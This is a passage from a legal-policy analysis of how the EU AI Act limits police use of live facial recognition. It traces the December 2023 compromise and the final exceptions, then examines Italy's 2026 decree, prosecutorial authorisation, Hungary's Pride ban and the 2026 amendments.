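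A fair test would take a list of wanted people, put a random half on the watchlist, and compare how many from each half the police had arrested six months later. None of the three forces' figures comes from such a comparison. The Cambridge researchers examined crime levels, and Big Brother Watch says they found no noticeable effect during or after deployments, but police could catch more wanted people without any visible change in local crime.

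The gap in the evidence matters legally because both the Commission and the Council allowed live identification only where it was strictly necessary. An arrest that police would have made anyway does not help to show that live identification was strictly necessary.

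## The compromise of December 2023 and its use in national law

By October 2023 the trilogues had settled many of the easier parts of the AI Act, but not police biometrics. Spain, which held the Council presidency, sent the other governments' ambassadors a note on a possible deal. A year earlier the Council had told ministers that its text clarified the objectives for live identification. Spain wrote more plainly in its note that the Council had "broadened the exceptions".

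The presidency suggested keeping the exceptions but making them narrower than in the Commission's draft. In exchange, the Parliament would give up or soften some of the other bans it had added to the Act. These were ideas for discussion that the governments had not agreed on, but the final law was close to them.

### How the negotiators reached a deal

The decisive trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators spent much of the first 22 hours on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind products such as chatbots. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules, but Agence Europe reported that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

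Prohibited practices and national security remained to be settled on Friday 8 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out* described exhausted negotiators going through proposals in separate rooms, while the Parliament still asked for a ban and the Council for more freedom. The negotiators reached an agreement shortly before midnight.

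The Parliament gave up its full ban on real-time identification. It obtained a closed list of serious crimes, an assessment of the risk to fundamental rights, and bans on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV and on recognising emotions at work or in schools. The Council kept its exemption for military and defence uses, even when a contractor runs the system. It also obtained an emergency procedure that lets police use a high-risk system before it has passed its conformity assessment.

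Agence Europe concluded that the Council "seemed to have the upper hand" that day, citing the many exemptions that member states had requested. This assessment is fair on whether police should have exceptions at all, but less so on how wide those exceptions are, because the presidency had already offered in October to abandon most of the Council's wider wording.

### What police may now do

The final AI Act is Regulation 2024/1689. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these objectives:

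- (i) a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing people;
- (ii) preventing a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
- (iii) locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the country concerned punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The purpose must be an investigation, a prosecution or the execution of a sentence.

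Annex II keeps 16 of the 32 categories on the arrest-warrant list and drops the rest, including fraud, corruption and product piracy. Most of the 16 are violent crimes, such as murder, rape, kidnapping, terrorism and armed robbery, or trafficking in people, organs, drugs, weapons and nuclear material. The others are sexual exploitation of children, sabotage, seizure of aircraft or ships, environmental crime, crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, and participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of these.

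The presidency's October list also had 16 categories, but it included arson and racism instead of environmental crime and the seizure of aircraft or ships. Environmental crime is the strangest category on the final list, because police could scan a station for somebody suspected of dumping toxic waste, if the maximum sentence is long enough, but not for a burglar who faces ten years.

Article 5(2) adds that police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". This is hard to reconcile with the third objective, which covers identifying suspects as well as locating them. The phrase most likely means that everyone on the watchlist must be a particular person whom police have a reason to look for. On that reading, police could not load a general database of past offenders and check passers-by against it.

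Before using a system, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, although in an emergency they may register it later. A judicial authority, or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, must then authorise each use in advance. The authority applies much the same test of necessity and proportionality as in the Commission's draft.

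In an emergency, police may start using the system without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results from the scan. The Council's text also required them to stop, but the duty to delete is new. The Act does not specify what happens to an arrest they have already made, but it forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on someone if the system's output is the only basis for it.

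Police must notify each use to the data-protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. Those authorities report once a year to the Commission, which publishes a report with combined figures. The presidency had suggested much fuller reporting, perhaps twice a year, covering how long each system ran, how many people were on the watchlist, roughly how many people it affected, and its error rate. The final Act requires only that the reporting template include the number of authorisation decisions and their results. Readers could therefore learn how many requests judges refused but not how many faces police scanned, which they would need to know to judge the combined effect of many small authorisations.

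Police who use retrospective identification to search for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are identifying a potential suspect for the first time based on facts directly linked to the offence. The Act does not limit these searches to listed crimes or require a national law to permit them.

### What became of the Council's changes

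| Council's change in 2022 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| A threat need not be imminent | Dropped, except that a terrorist attack need only be foreseeable |
| Threats to health | Dropped |
| Threats to critical infrastructure | Narrowed to disruption that imminently endangers life or physical safety (recital 33) |
| Searches for any "natural person" | Dropped; the person must be a suspect |
| Other offences with a maximum of five years or more | Dropped |
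| "On their behalf" | Kept in the definition of law enforcement, but not repeated in the ban |
| "Instantaneously or near instantaneously" | Dropped; short delays count as real time again |
| "Active involvement" as the test of remote identification | Kept |
| Stricter urgent procedure | Kept and tightened |
| Police exception from the two-person check | Kept where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate |
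| No registration of police systems | Narrowed to registration in a non-public part of the database |
| Identity checks and border control areas | Kept, in recitals 33 and 19 |
| National security outside the Act | Kept for systems used exclusively for that purpose |

The Council lost nearly everything it had added to the list of objectives. It did much better on definitions and exemptions, which attracted less attention but may matter as much in practice. For instance, police may still stop a misidentified passer-by after only one officer has looked at the match.

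Article 3(46) now defines law enforcement as activities carried out by law-enforcement authorities "or on their behalf". The ban covers use "for the purposes of law enforcement", so it still applies to contractors. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, "on their behalf" includes private companies that police ask to do part of their work. This supports the reading that the phrase prevents police from avoiding the ban by outsourcing.

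The railway company that scans for the police is therefore under the ban, with the same exceptions as the police themselves. The other three test cases come out as follows:

- **The substation.** A plan to disable it is not enough, unless the power cut would imminently endanger people, for example in a hospital without a generator. Police could still look for a suspect if the plan already amounts to sabotage punishable by at least four years, and terrorism has its own rule.
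- **The burglar.** Police may not run the search, because burglary is not in Annex II.
- **The fraudster.** Police may not run this search either, although both the Commission and the Council would have allowed it.

The final law is much stricter than the Commission's draft, as the fraud case shows. Police may look for suspects in half as many categories of crime, and the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. They may search for victims of only three kinds of crime, rather than of any crime. The final law also adds the 24-hour limit, the duty to delete and the annual reports.

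On missing people, however, the final Act is wider than both the Commission's draft and the presidency's October offer. The draft named missing children as an example of potential crime victims, while the Act covers missing people of any age, apparently whether or not police suspect a crime. The change probably matters most for people with dementia, who are hard to find quickly and have little ability to object to being found.

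### Italy's decree

A country that wants to use the exceptions still needs a national law that allows it, and must now notify the Commission of that law within 30 days of adopting it. The Italian government gave preliminary approval to such a law, a legislative decree, on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament two weeks later.

The draft, published as Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), defined police activity as law enforcement by the offices and commands of the police forces, which left out activity by others on their behalf. Under this wording, an Italian railway company that scanned people for the police would have been subject to the EU ban, with no national law allowing it to use the exceptions. The draft did allow private companies to help the police develop AI systems.

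Article 8 of the decree covers live identification in two situations, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026): preventing a specific and serious threat, and searching for missing people or victims of certain crimes. Police may compare faces only with a database built for that particular use, and they must delete it when the authorisation expires.

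Italy appears to have kept live searches for suspects. Camera dei Deputati's *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a paper submitted at a parliamentary hearing, discusses how Article 8 relates to an Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure. It separately discusses the exclusion of drug trafficking from real-time use, which would hardly be necessary if suspects were out of scope altogether. The government probably put the rules on searches for suspects in the code, next to the other rules on investigations.

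### The Commission's warning

Most of the public argument was about Article 10, which covered recorded footage. According to *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026), the draft let police collect the biometric data of everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares, stadiums and public events, and store it for seven days. If someone committed a crime there, police could compare the stored data. The government answered that collection and recognition were separate steps and that biometric processing would start only after an offence. Italy's data-protection authority wanted the decree to state this explicitly and thought its definition of sensitive places was too broad.

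At the end of July a Commission spokesperson warned that the AI Act prohibits live identification in public spaces "barring strictly limited exceptions". This did not fully address the Italian argument, because the rules on retrospective identification apply when police compare data five days later. But if police matched stored faces ten minutes after a fight broke out in a stadium, while the crowd was still inside, that would probably count as real-time use, because the final definition includes short delays. Annex II would not cover a fight that injured nobody seriously.

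The Council of Ministers approved the decree with changes on 4 August. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) linked the changes to the EU's warning, though the governing parties had also disagreed among themselves. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported that the new version ruled out permanent biometric archives and required police to delete images after seven days. Cimmarusti's *Real-time facial recognition* explained that police also need a prosecutor's authorisation for retrospective searches and must request it within 24 hours of activating the system. The first draft had not required this.

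The decree became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 and entered into force on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

### Can a prosecutor authorise a live scan?

Under the procedure that Il Post described, a police chief sends a reasoned request to the public prosecutor, who decides how, when and for how long police may use the system. In urgent cases police can start after telling the prosecutor orally. They then have 24 hours to apply and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide, so a scan could run for two days without approval. This is compatible with the AI Act, which sets a deadline for the request but none for the decision.

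A committee of the Chamber of Deputies had proposed the broader word "magistrate", which in Italy covers judges as well as prosecutors, but Cimmarusti reported that the government specified the prosecutor. Accounts of the judge's role are less clear. Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister, said the prosecutor and the judge for preliminary investigations would divide control, but did not explain how. Il Giornale described a double check by both. One plausible explanation is that prosecutors authorise the preventive scans and searches for missing people in Article 8, while judges deal with some searches for suspects under the code.

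Il Post noted the objection that elsewhere in Italian criminal procedure a judge, rather than a prosecutor, grants this kind of authorisation, because the prosecutor represents one side of the case. The AI Act requires authorisation from a "judicial authority" or an independent administrative one, and whether a prosecutor qualifies depends on what the authority must be independent from.

If prosecutors must be independent of the government, Italian prosecutors should qualify. The constitution protects them from ministerial orders, and the EU's Court of Justice has accepted prosecutors with that kind of independence as judicial authorities for issuing European arrest warrants. If they must be independent of the investigation, the Court's 2021 *Prokuratuur* judgment counts against them. The Court held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation, and may later bring the case to trial, cannot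 authorise access to phone traffic and location data. Later that year, Italy changed its law to require a judge's approval for access to phone records.

The second comparison seems closer. Whoever authorises a live scan must weigh the interests of thousands of passers-by against the needs of the police, and a prosecutor trying to solve a kidnapping would struggle to do that impartially. The objection is weaker when police are looking for a missing pensioner and there is no suspect to prosecute. Italy could remove most of the doubt by sending every request connected with a criminal investigation to a judge.

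The day after the decree took effect, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that the EU's fundamental-rights agency was monitoring concerns about live recognition in Europe. Annual figures on Italian use are unlikely before 2027, since police could not use the new rules until the last three months of 2026.

### Hungary, Ireland and Denmark

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition for petty offences, including taking part in a banned assembly, and police then banned that year's Budapest Pride. Petty offences are not in Annex II, so matching marchers' faces in real time would breach the AI Act. If police compare photographs days later, the list of offences does not apply, although the rules on retrospective searches and on data protection still could. The marchers' protection therefore depends a good deal on the length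 of a "significant delay", which the Commission left open in 2021.

Denmark has a general exemption from EU law on policing and criminal justice. Under recital 41, the police exceptions and their conditions do not bind it in that field, so it does not need an enabling law under Article 5. Ireland keeps the more limited exemption it had in the Council's text, now in recital 40. Neither exemption by itself permits live scanning, and Danish and Irish police remain subject to human-rights law and national data-protection law.

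### The 2026 amendments

The AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification by police has applied since February 2025. The EU amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* (Padella, 2026). The Commission had not proposed changing the police exceptions, and its spokesperson still called the rule "a clear prohibition" a few days after the package took effect.

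The amendments do, however, postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Antigone, an Italian prisoners' rights group, pointed out. Those rules include the two-person check on matches and the EU requirement of authorisation for retrospective searches. Italian police can therefore use live identification for 14 months before the two-person check could apply to them. Until then, anyone the system misidentifies has to rely on Article 5's ban on decisions based solely on the system's output, and on whatever human review Italian law requires. The June draft required qualified staff to review results before police used them in decisions affecting someone's rights, but did not require a second reviewer.
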